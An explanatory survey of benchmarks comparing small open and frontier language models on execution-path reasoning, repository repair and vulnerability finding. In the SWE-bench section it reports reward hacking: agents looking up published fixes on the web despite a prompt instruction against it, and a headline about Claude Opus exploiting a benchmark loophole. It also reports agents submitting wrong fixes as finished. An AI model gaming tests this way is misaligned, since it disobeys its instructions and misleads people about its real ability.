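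A bug finder often has to work out which input would drive a program down a particular path. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, using solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. They ran each program and recorded the path it took: every statement, the outcome of every condition and the number of each loop iteration. The model received the path and had to find an input that would reproduce it exactly. The 509 paths averaged 233 statements, 103 of them branches.

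Gemma 3 12B found a correct input for 11.4 per cent of the paths and GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's cheapest tier at the time, for 14.5 per cent. Gemma 3 27B scored 17.1 per cent, Qwen3 30B 36.5 and GPT-4.1 46.8. The five models with reasoning training scored highest, from 52.1 per cent for o3-mini to 65.6 for o4-mini. None of those five was small, and none of the small models had reasoning switched on, so the gap between 11 and 66 per cent reflects differences in both size and reasoning. Size probably accounts for the smaller part, given how much reasoning improved results in the other tests.

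Path length affected the gap much as the p^n formula suggests. On paths with fewer than 10 branches, the best models without reasoning did about as well as those with it. Between 10 and 50 branches, the strongest reasoning models stayed above 60 per cent while the others fell below 40. Beyond 50, nearly all models were below 40 per cent and their ranking became erratic.

Wang and colleagues also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts to find the first mistake in each. Thirteen of these mistakes came from misunderstanding a library function, seven from misreading a loop, and only one from an arithmetic error. Computation errors were far more common in Abdollahi and colleagues' output-prediction tests, so the mix of errors probably depends on the task, though 50 cases from one model is a small sample.

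### Several functions at once

Yan and colleagues built their benchmark, SX-Bench, by joining simple functions into larger programs. Each program combines eight or nine functions on average, in sequence, in loops or in conditional branches. The model must work out how many basic operations a program performs for a given input. The average is about 15 in the easier reasoning set and about 70 in the hard set. Each program comes with several inputs, nine on average in the hard set, and the model gets credit only if it is right on all of them.

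OpenAI's o3 scored 78.4 per cent on the hard set in August 2025. The best small model, Qwen3-32B with reasoning, scored 35.3 per cent, and Qwen3-14B scored 19.4 per cent. The scoring widens the gap because a model gets credit for a program only if all nine of its answers are correct. If those answers were independent, the scores would correspond to about 97 per cent accuracy per answer for o3 and 89 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Yan and colleagues also capped each response at 16,000 tokens, which may have cut off some long chains of reasoning.

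*SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) seems to show a different result. It contains 9,072 multiple-choice questions about 12 well-known Python projects. About half require connecting the definition of a function or class with a place where the code uses it. The rest are about how two such elements interact and draw on three separate pieces of code. The models saw only the relevant pieces of code, the question and four options.

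Fifteen models scored between 19.94 and 74.41 per cent, and size had little to do with rank among models with more than about 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B came first. Gemma 3 4B was 2.4 points behind it, and Qwen3 4B scored 70.05 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 60.98 per cent, about the same as gpt-oss-20b. Reasoning did not reliably help. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored 7.6 points lower than the ordinary version.

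A 4-billion-parameter model's higher score than DeepSeek-R1 does not show that it understands large projects better. The scores may partly measure how closely a model agrees with Llama 3.2 3B, the very small model that wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. Where its "correct" answer was wrong, a stronger model that chose the right one would lose the point. Elkoussy and Perez corrected 66 answers, but only where at least 11 of the 12 larger models agreed on a different option, so errors that divided those models remained. Llama 3.2 3B also took the test and came fourth, ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the questions have no firm answer, such as whether a function call introduces "unnecessary dependencies".

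When Elkoussy and Perez replaced the hand-picked pieces of code with a standard search over each project, the ten best matches contained on average only 45 per cent of the pieces needed to answer a question. Adding irrelevant code to the right pieces lowered the three best models' scores by less than 1.5 points each. A tool that finds code only by similarity matching will often give its model, whatever its size, too little of the code it needs.

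### Whole programs: ICALL-BENCH

*ICALL-BENCH* (Yao, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026), the most demanding of these tests, asks about indirect calls in complete compiled programs. An ordinary call names its target, as `search` names `pick` in the earlier example. An indirect call jumps to whichever function's address is stored at a certain place in memory when the call runs. Programs use such calls for plug-ins, event handlers and the methods of C++ objects. To list the functions that an indirect call can reach, an analyst has to find the code that might write an address to that place, which is often in another function. Tools that track data through a program can't follow it past an indirect call they can't resolve.

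Yao and colleagues compiled 50 open-source C and C++ programs, averaging 941 functions each, both with and without compiler optimisation. They then stripped the names from the 100 binaries (compiled programs), leaving only machine code and numerical addresses. For every indirect call in a binary, the model had to list all possible targets.

#### How the scoring works

Nobody has a complete list of the true targets of indirect calls, so Yao and colleagues built a partial one. They ran each program for 24 hours on automatically generated inputs and recorded the 40,564 different jumps that indirect calls made. These jumps are real, but there may be others. Because the list is incomplete, a model could score well by naming far too many targets, so the researchers also added calls and functions to the source code before compiling. They knew the complete set of targets for 802 of the added calls.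 Some of the added functions were decoys, which look like plausible targets but which no indirect call reaches.

A binary counts as a success only if the model's answer meets all these conditions:

- it includes every target that the researchers recorded;
- it lists nothing extra at the calls with a known complete set;
- it names no decoy.

One wrong call therefore fails the whole binary. By the p^n formula, a model that was right at 99.9 per cent of calls would pass a binary with 500 scored calls only 61 per cent of the time. But a model can miss a real target and still pass if that target never came up in the 24 hours. BinDSA, a recent conventional program for this job, passed none of the binaries.

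#### Three levels of access

In the text-only condition, the model received the whole program as a listing of machine instructions and had no tools. This was feasible only for the 50 binaries whose listings came to less than a million tokens. In the second condition, an agent could inspect the binary with standard analysis programs but could not run it or use the internet. In the third, the agent could also run the binary, install software and search the web. Agents had up to three hours or 600 turns, and each model ran once on each binary.

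| Model | Harness for the agent conditions | Text only, 50 binaries | Inspection tools, 100 binaries | Tools, execution and internet, 100 binaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 48% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 32% | 72% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 16% | 46% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | ZCode | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 2% | 23% | 27% |

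The lower three models cost under a dollar per binary, against about $12 for the other two. The paper gives no parameter counts, so these results cannot show how a model running on a workstation would score. The cheaper models can score far below the other two on this task, and their scores differ a lot from one another.

The table compares combinations of model and harness, because most of the models ran in their own makers' software. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of the harness by also running two of the cheaper models in OpenCode. With inspection tools, GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 23 to 16 per cent and GLM-5.3 Flash from 25 to 24. In that harness, the three cheaper models scored 46, 24 and 16 per cent. Harness effects this large cannot explain the gap of more than 50 points between Luna and Opus 5, but either they or chance could explain the 9-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6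 Sol.

Inspection tools raised every model's score on the 50 smaller binaries by between 30 and 58 points. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash rose from 16 to 74 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol from 32 to 88. The paper does not list scores for the 50 larger binaries, but they can be calculated from the totals for all 100, and come to 18 per cent for the DeepSeek model and 56 for Sol. Tools made the cheaper DeepSeek model nearly competitive on the smaller binaries, where it trailed Sol by 14 points, but much less so on the larger ones, where it trailed by 38.

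Running the program and searching the web had mixed effects. The DeepSeek model gained 11 points, largely by confirming its guesses, while Sol lost 10. Sol often tried to rebuild the program from public source code instead of examining the binary. Across the five models, 54 successes turned into failures and 55 failures into successes. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which cannot be measured with only one run per binary.

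#### What the agents got wrong

Many of the cheaper models' failures were incomplete answers. With inspection tools, GLM-5.3 Flash left 31 of the 100 answers incomplete and Luna 21, compared with 2 for Opus 5 and 3 for Sol. But even among finished answers, GLM-5.3 Flash passed only about 36 per cent and Luna about 29 per cent, so running out of time or turns was not the main problem.

Opus 5 failed on 19 binaries, which contained 742 wrongly resolved calls, an average of about 39 each. The mistakes evidently came in clusters, which makes sense if misreading one table of addresses affects every call that uses it.

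The mistakes resemble the one that is easy to make in the `search` example, where the uncleaned text sits next to the cleaned text. In libxml2, a widely used library, a call reads an address from a slot that initially points to `malloc`, a standard function for reserving memory. Another function later overwrites the slot, but the agents that failed here had stopped at the initial value. At another call in the same library, the program stores two addresses side by side with a single instruction. Several agents found the correct pair of functions but mixed up which was which.

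### Why a bigger model sometimes scores lower

In most of these tests, at least one larger model scores lower than a smaller one. This could be because adding parameters stops helping with this kind of reasoning, because some test formats produce odd rankings, or because the models differ more in training than in size.

Format is a good explanation for the largest reversals. *SWE-QA* is one example, and Wang and colleagues found another. They also gave their models 2,010 paths through 120 programs and asked them to label each path as possible, impossible or crashing on a division by zero. Gemma 3 12B, which had been the worst at finding inputs, came second of 14 on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each label. It scored 60.4 per cent, against 46.7 for Gemma 3 27B, 51.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.2 for o4-mini.

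DeepSeek-R1 labelled only 27 per cent of the crashing paths as crashes and called most of the others impossible. In one example from Wang and colleagues, it correctly located the division by zero, but kept reconsidering and changed its answer because the listed path gave an outcome for the condition that crashed. The instructions asked for the crash label in such cases, but a condition that crashes has no outcome, so "impossible" is a defensible reading, and a model that thinks harder is more likely to notice this. Wang and colleagues call the behaviour overthinking, and they found that longer chains of reasoning went with lower accuracy even among paths of similar length. Either way, builders can learn more from the reversal about the labels than about models' ability to follow a path. In the tests that require an exact value or a working input, no small model came close to first place.

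The reversals within the Qwen3 family need a different explanation. On SX-Bench with reasoning on, Qwen3-32B scored 55.9 per cent overall and Qwen3-235B 54.0, which looks like a limit to scaling. But the larger model has only 22 billion active parameters, fewer than the 32B model. Ranked by active parameters, the four Qwen3 models line up:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Overall score, reasoning on | Overall score, reasoning off |
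|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 44.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 45.9% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 54.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 55.9% | 16.7% |

Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the order does not hold with reasoning off. But the pattern is a reason not to treat the 235-billion-parameter model's score as evidence that size has stopped helping. Where Wang and colleagues tested two sizes from one family without reasoning, the larger model was better at finding inputs, by 6 points for Gemma 3 and 9 for Qwen3, though the Qwen3 gain is small for an eightfold increase in total parameters.

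Training made a larger difference than size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same size, but R1 was trained to reason. It found correct inputs for 64.4 per cent of Wang and colleagues' paths, against 34.8 per cent for V3. Training to write code did not produce a similar gain. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, scored 36.2 per cent, slightly below the general-purpose Qwen3 30B.

How much a model reasons can matter more than whether it is a small model or a frontier one. On the long runs in the October 2026 test, Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning predicted 44 per cent of outputs correctly, compared with 33 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning. Builders who turn down a frontier model's reasoning to save tokens may get worse answers to such questions than they would from a small model on their own workstation.

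## Repairing real repositories: small open models against frontier models

In the tests so far, a model had to produce a value, an input or a list of call targets. A repair agent has to change a program so that it works, usually in a project too large to read in full. It can run the code and catch some of its own mistakes, but it also has to choose the steps itself.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

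SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, is the best-known test of repairing real repositories. Its tasks come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) with the change that resolved it. The agent receives the issue's text and the repository (all the project's files) as it stood before the change, and has to edit the code. The scoring program then runs two sets of tests hidden from the agent. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after, so they catch edits that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

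OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaner subset of SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500. Each task has an estimate of how long a person would need to complete it: under 15 minutes for 194 tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 261, one to four hours for 42, and more than four hours for 3. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, counted 231 tasks from a single project, Django, a framework for building websites.

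One of the Django tasks shows why even a small repair takes several dependent steps. When somebody tries to log in without a username, Django's login function makes a pointless database query. The published fix adds two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. Some sites identify people by another field, such as an email address, and the function fetches that value only after it finds the ordinary username empty. The new lines have to come after this fallback, or they would lock those users out. To place them correctly, an agent has to find the function, notice the fallback and work out what it is for.

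Harder tasks take far more steps. On the 45 tasks estimated to take more than an hour, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made about 32 to 39 model calls per task in the Claude Code harness. The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made about 104 calls per task in the same harness and solved less than a third as many tasks.

### Seven models in the same harnesses

Those counts come from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), in which Liu and Han ran seven models through three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with their own tools for reading and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. During a run, the agent could connect to the model but not to the web. Liu and Han set out to compare harnesses, and found that switching harnesses usually changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The differences between models were much larger, which makes the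 study useful for comparing model sizes.

They dropped eight tasks that need a web service and split the rest into the 45 hardest and 447 easier ones. Four models ran on both sets. The table gives each model's average over all its runs, with the range in brackets.

| Model | 447 easier tasks | 45 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (small) | 70% (67–72) | 26% (10–15 tasks) |
| Qwen3.8-27B (small) | 76% (70–79) | 39% (14–20 tasks) |
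| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (cheaper tier) | 83% (81–84) | 53% (20–27 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (frontier) | 94% (93–95) | 82% (36–38 tasks) |

The Opus figure for the easier set covers the 391 tasks that the model completed in all three harnesses. Liu and Han ran the two Qwen models at 16 bits per parameter, not in the four-bit versions that fit on a laptop.

Qwen3.8-27B trails Opus 5.5 by 18 points on the easier tasks and by 43 on the hardest, which would take a person more than an hour. Over all 492 tasks the gap is about 20 points, because the hardest tasks make up only 9 per cent of the benchmark. Overall, Qwen3.8-27B solves roughly four tasks for every five that Opus solves, but on the hardest tasks it solves fewer than half as many as Opus. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trails Opus by 24 points on the easier tasks and by 56 on the hardest.

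Hard repairs may simply take more steps than easier ones, rather than needing an ability that small models lack. Under the p^n formula, if a hard task is like an easier one with 3.4 times as many steps, a model that passes a share s of the easier tasks should pass s^3.4 of the hard ones. That predicts pass rates of 29 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 39 for Qwen3.8-27B, 53 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 81 for Opus 5.5. The measured rates are 26, 39, 53 and 82. This is not proof, because 3.4 was chosen to fit the measured rates and real steps are neither equal nor independent. But the same number fits four models of very different strength, which makes the explanation plausible.

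Most of the 45 published fixes touch a single file, and most attempts edited that file. Liu and Han measured how much the sets of edited files overlapped between two attempts at the same task, using five models that did not include Opus. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.80 for attempts by the same model in the same harness and 0.74 for attempts by different models. For these five models, finding the right file was not the main difference between successful and failed attempts.

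Failed attempts also gave little warning. In most of them, the model stopped on its own, apparently treating the task as finished, instead of running out of time or memory. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found the same pattern in coding agents built on very small models, which typically failed by submitting a wrong fix after about a minute and a half. Unless a tool has its own tests, a tidy but wrong patch is much harder for it to detect than a run that hits a limit.

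### Fixes from memory and fixes from the web

The issues and their fixes are public, so a model can pass by recalling a fix from its training text or by looking it up during the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives evidence that frontier models saw some of the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern for checking Django usernames and the line numbers of the change.

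OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4 per cent of them flawed. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. For example, one task in pylint, a Python code checker, is to improve the handling of type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different function name. Other tests check for features that the issue does not describe.

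These flaws make very high scores suspicious. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs models in mini-SWE-agent, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent. It therefore failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Opus 5.5, working offline in Claude Code, failed about 34 of Liu and Han's 492 tasks and must have passed at least 40 of the flawed ones. Memory of solutions from training is the more natural explanation for much of this, and cutting off the web doesn't remove it. Better models may also be better at guessing the names a project's maintainers would have chosen.

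Looking up the answer was also common in Liu and Han's early runs, when agents had web access. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts (71 per cent), and in nearly all of those they then edited a file. Attempts that fetched the fix passed 96 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for attempts that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these runs and blocked web access at the network level, because an instruction in the prompt had not been enough.

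This may be why the Vals AI leaderboard shows small and cheap models so much closer to the frontier. Vals AI describes its test environments as isolated sandboxes and does not report whether agents could reach the web. Its scores for the 45 hardest tasks can be set beside the offline ones:

| Model | Liu and Han, offline | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 18 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20 and 18 | 38 |
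| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36, 35 and 35 | 41 |

The first three models ran in mini-SWE-agent in both columns, while Liu and Han ran Opus 5 in Claude Code. Token limits and other settings also differed, so web access is not the only possible cause of the score changes. But models from Chinese developers gain the most, and in Liu and Han's audit such models fetched fixes, while Claude hardly ever did. The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Opus 5 shrinks from about 18 tasks to 10 between the two columns.

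The two problems probably bias the comparison in opposite directions. Larger models memorise more text, so fixes in the training data should inflate frontier models' scores more. Fixes found on the web inflated the scores of the DeepSeek and Qwen models. An offline score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore overstate a small model's disadvantage, and a score with web access may understate it. A fair comparison needs tasks whose answers have never been published.

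### Newer and harder tests

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer but also come from the histories of existing projects. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, and others have tests that cover too little to catch an incomplete fix.

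Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a workstation, scores 61.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in tests by its maker, Alibaba's Qwen team. The same table lists 53.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from six months earlier, in February 2026. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Qwen corrected the benchmark's problematic tasks before running its own models but copied the Opus score from Anthropic's official figure. The comparison with other small models is fairer, since Qwen ran those itself on the corrected tasks. Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5 per cent and Muse Glimmer-30B scored 51.2 per cent.

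DeepSWE avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI describes it as a benchmark of 113 long tasks across 91 repositories and five programming languages. The startup Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions back to the projects, so there is no published fix to memorise or look up. The agents also have no internet access. Each task has a hand-written checker that accepts any implementation that behaves correctly. DeepSWE also separates models better. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the top models had similar scores on SWE-bench Pro, but on DeepSWE's first release GPT-5.5 scored 70 per cent and its nearest rival 54. According to the article's headline, Claude Opus had exploited a loophole in a benchmark, so this behaviour is not limited to Chinese models.

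Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2 per cent on the revised version, DeepSWE 1.1. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects results from several evaluators, lists 77.9 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 74.3 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The small model is 32 to 36 points behind, on tasks that no model could have memorised. Qwen ran its model in Claude Code, while Gemini and GPT-6 ran in mini-SWE-agent. But in Liu and Han's study, switching between those two harnesses changed Qwen3.8-27B's score by only a point or two on the easier tasks and about five on the hardest, far too little to close the gap.

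The small model's predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 13.3 on DeepSWE 1.1, so one generation of training roughly tripled the score without adding parameters. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 70 to 86 per cent between the same two models. The older model failed almost seven in eight DeepSWE tasks, so a builder who looked only at SWE-bench Verified, the easier benchmark, would have overestimated how well it handled long jobs.

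Cheaper tiers cover the space in between. Qwen3.8-Flash scores 58.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8, close to the frontier.

Small models do better on shorter tasks in one familiar setting. The Ruby on Rails project (2026), which develops a popular web framework, tests models on 21 tasks with three attempts each. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 76 per cent. The small model was two points behind GPT-5.6 Terra and ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna at 73 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 70. Differences of a few points mean little with only 21 tasks, but the 27-billion-parameter model is plainly in the same range as several paid models on this test.

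In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the baseline agent, which ran a very small model, succeeded in 323 of 1,600 attempts at 248 tasks, or 20.2 per cent. On 26 tasks that the study also gave to a 31-billion-parameter model, the larger model solved 11 at least once, and the very small one solved 5 of those 11 and no others. The very small model was cheaper per attempt but not per solved task. The study treats this comparison as descriptive only, because the two models ran on different machines with different set-ups. It also found that the baseline's success rate varied from 7 to 34 per cent among the repositories with the most tasks. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a builder whose customers write very different code should expect the published score to be too high or too low for that code.

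### How far behind: two different lags

Raschka found a 93-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that no workstation can run. That figure depends on the date of measurement, since the lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and has grown by a day each day since. The lag for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real lag is longer.

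The lag also depends on the kind of task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems, which, like repair, takes many dependent steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the long one. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether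 a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the task. Still, the open-weight models fell further behind on the longer task, as the small models did on repairs.

On a general index, a small open model's lag behind frontier models can look as short as a much larger open model's. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted in August that the 27-billion-parameter model had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna and come within a point of both GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion.

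That near-tie disappears on long repository work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 75.5 on DeepSWE 1.1, level with the frontier models, while Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2. Both makers used Claude Code as the harness and both models have open weights, so the 33-point gap isn't due to the harness or to openness, which leaves size and training.

Nobody has calculated how many days small models lag behind on repair tasks, but Qwen's own table allows a rough lower bound. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 78.2 for Opus 4.6. On NL2Repo-Bench, which asks for a whole repository written from a description, it scored 42.3 against 47.6. Opus 4.6 was already six months old, so the small model was more than six months behind on those two tests. The lag is probably longer on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 70 per cent on the first version of that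 benchmark, and four months later the small model was still 28 points short of it on the revised version.

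## Recognising a bug and finding one

A SWE-bench task starts with a report of what is wrong. A tool that looks for unreported bugs has no such report, so it has to search thousands of functions for the few that deserve a close look, and recognise whether the code in them is flawed. A test that gives a model the flawed function measures only recognition, so a model can do well on it and still be poor at search.

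This difference was at the centre of a dispute in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to the company, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in all the major operating systems and web browsers. Only selected organisations got access to it. Within two days, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, replied that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. The argument runs as follows:

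1. Given the function that contains a flaw, cheap models recognise the flaw.
2. Ordinary software can pick out the functions worth examining.
3. The system around the model therefore matters more than the model.

Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the conclusion. AISLE has since announced that it is joining Cohere, a maker of language models.

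### Eight models and one function

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The flawed function reserves 128 bytes of memory, fills 32 of them with a header, and then copies in a credential whose length the sender of the message chooses. Nothing checks that the credential fits into the remaining 96 bytes. Fort gave this function to eight models, each in a single request without tools, and told them the length came from the network. All eight found the flaw.

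Of the eight models, only gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B clearly fit on a workstation. Three others, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, have open weights but are much larger. Fort gives no size for Mistral's Codestral or Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Nikolić estimates that the Google model is too big for a workstation. The post often describes models by their active parameters, which makes gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active, sound small enough for a laptop.

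Recognising the FreeBSD flaw takes few steps, and one function contains nearly everything a model needs. Fort also tested a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, that requires a longer chain of reasoning. A model has to recognise that the code never checks a number against its lower limit, that comparisons between very distant numbers give the wrong answer, that two conditions which seem to exclude each other can therefore both hold, and finally that the program will use a pointer that points to nothing. Only gpt-oss-120b gave the whole chain, and Kimi K2 gave part of it. Gemma 4 31B traced the last step but missed the others, gpt-oss-20b missed all of them, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure. The prompt had included a hint to consider how the numbers wrap around. One flaw of each kind is weak evidence, but the results agree with the tests on longer programs, where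 small models did about as well as large ones on short chains but worse on long ones.

The smaller models did better in a third test, which used a short Java program from the OWASP benchmark, a public set of security exercises. As in the `search` example, the program puts a visitor's text into a list beside harmless text and builds a database query from one of the items. Here it uses the harmless item, so the code is safe. gpt-oss-20b correctly judged the code safe, as did Qwen3 32B in three of four attempts, while most OpenAI and Anthropic models wrongly called it vulnerable. Fort calls the pattern close to inverse scaling. But it rests on one program, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 now pass the test, which Fort first ran in May 2025.

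### What happens when the code is sound

After the post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through the models again, up to three times each. Every run found the flaw in the original. On the repaired version, only 6 of 19 runs correctly cleared the code. gpt-oss-120b was right in all three of its runs and Qwen3 32B in two of three, while gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 were wrong every time. The usual mistake was to claim that a negative length could pass the new check, although the variable's type does not allow negative numbers.

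Sensitivity on this function was 100 per cent, but specificity was about 32 per cent, so a score of eight out of eight is weak evidence of how well a model would work in a scanner.

Specificity matters even more in a real scan, because nearly all code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one in 1,000 has a flaw. A tool with perfect sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity flags all 10 flawed functions, but it also flags 999 of the 9,990 sound ones. Somebody has to read about 100 false alarms for each real flaw.

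In general, if a share b of functions is flawed, the number of false alarms for each flaw found is

(1 − specificity) × (1 − b) / (sensitivity × b).

Halving the sensitivity doubles the number of false alarms per flaw found, from 100 to 200. Raising the specificity from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the number from 100 to about 10, and raising it to 99.9 per cent cuts it to one. Fort proposes having cheap models read every file, on the grounds that "a thousand adequate detectives" will beat one brilliant one. Reading every file also maximises the amount of sound code they read, so their specificity would have to be very high.

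A second review that removes 90 per cent of the false alarms would cut them from 100 to 10. But this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is unlikely if both are the same model reading the same text.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, repeated the test of flawed and repaired code on a much larger scale. They gave 68 models up to 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair consisting of a flawed function and its repaired version. A model got a pair right if it flagged the first and cleared the second. No model managed this for more than 27 per cent of pairs. The scores of four of them, with sensitivity and specificity calculated from the published outcomes, are:

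| Model | Flawed functions flagged | Repaired functions cleared | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 44% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 45% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 16% | 11% |

The last column mostly shows how often a model gives different answers to two similar functions, since random guessing would get 25 per cent of pairs right. Qwen3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, scores higher in that column than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. But it also got 11 per cent of pairs exactly backwards, flagging the repaired function and clearing the flawed one, compared with 2 per cent for Opus 4.8. For 37 of the 68 models, right and reversed pairs were about equally common, as they would be if the models ignored the repair.

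Parts of the test may also be nearly impossible. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier research that found many wrong labels in such datasets, and many functions that are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. No model can detect those vulnerabilities from the function alone, so the near-tie between small and frontier models is partly a floor effect. Repaired functions are also especially hard to recognise as sound, because they differ from the flawed versions by only a line or two. A specificity of 45 per cent on them therefore does not mean that a scanner would flag more than half of the functions in an ordinary program.

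A model can reach a correct verdict through wrong reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) checked the reasoning as well as the answer, and found that fewer than 30 per cent of responses gave correct reasoning for both versions of the same code.

### From the function to the file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software and so also has a commercial interest, published its own test, *Needles and haystacks* (2026), on 17 April. It used the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight runs for each of five models. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.6-Plus, none of which is small. In one version, the model received the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. In the other, it received only the flawed function.

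When given whole files, the models never produced the complete finding in 80 runs, and they reported the right function as their main finding in only three. Opus 4.6 named the FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but always reported something else first. It missed the OpenBSD function every time. Qwen3.6-Plus named the OpenBSD function in all eight runs and the FreeBSD function in one.

Results improved sharply when the models were given only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs and Qwen3.6-Plus in seven. (Semgrep reports no successes for DeepSeek-R1 in its text but four in its run-by-run table.) The OpenBSD flaw remained hard to identify. Models mentioned all three parts that Semgrep was looking for in only 4 of 40 runs, and in one of those four the model still concluded that the code was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the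 flaw in all eight runs.

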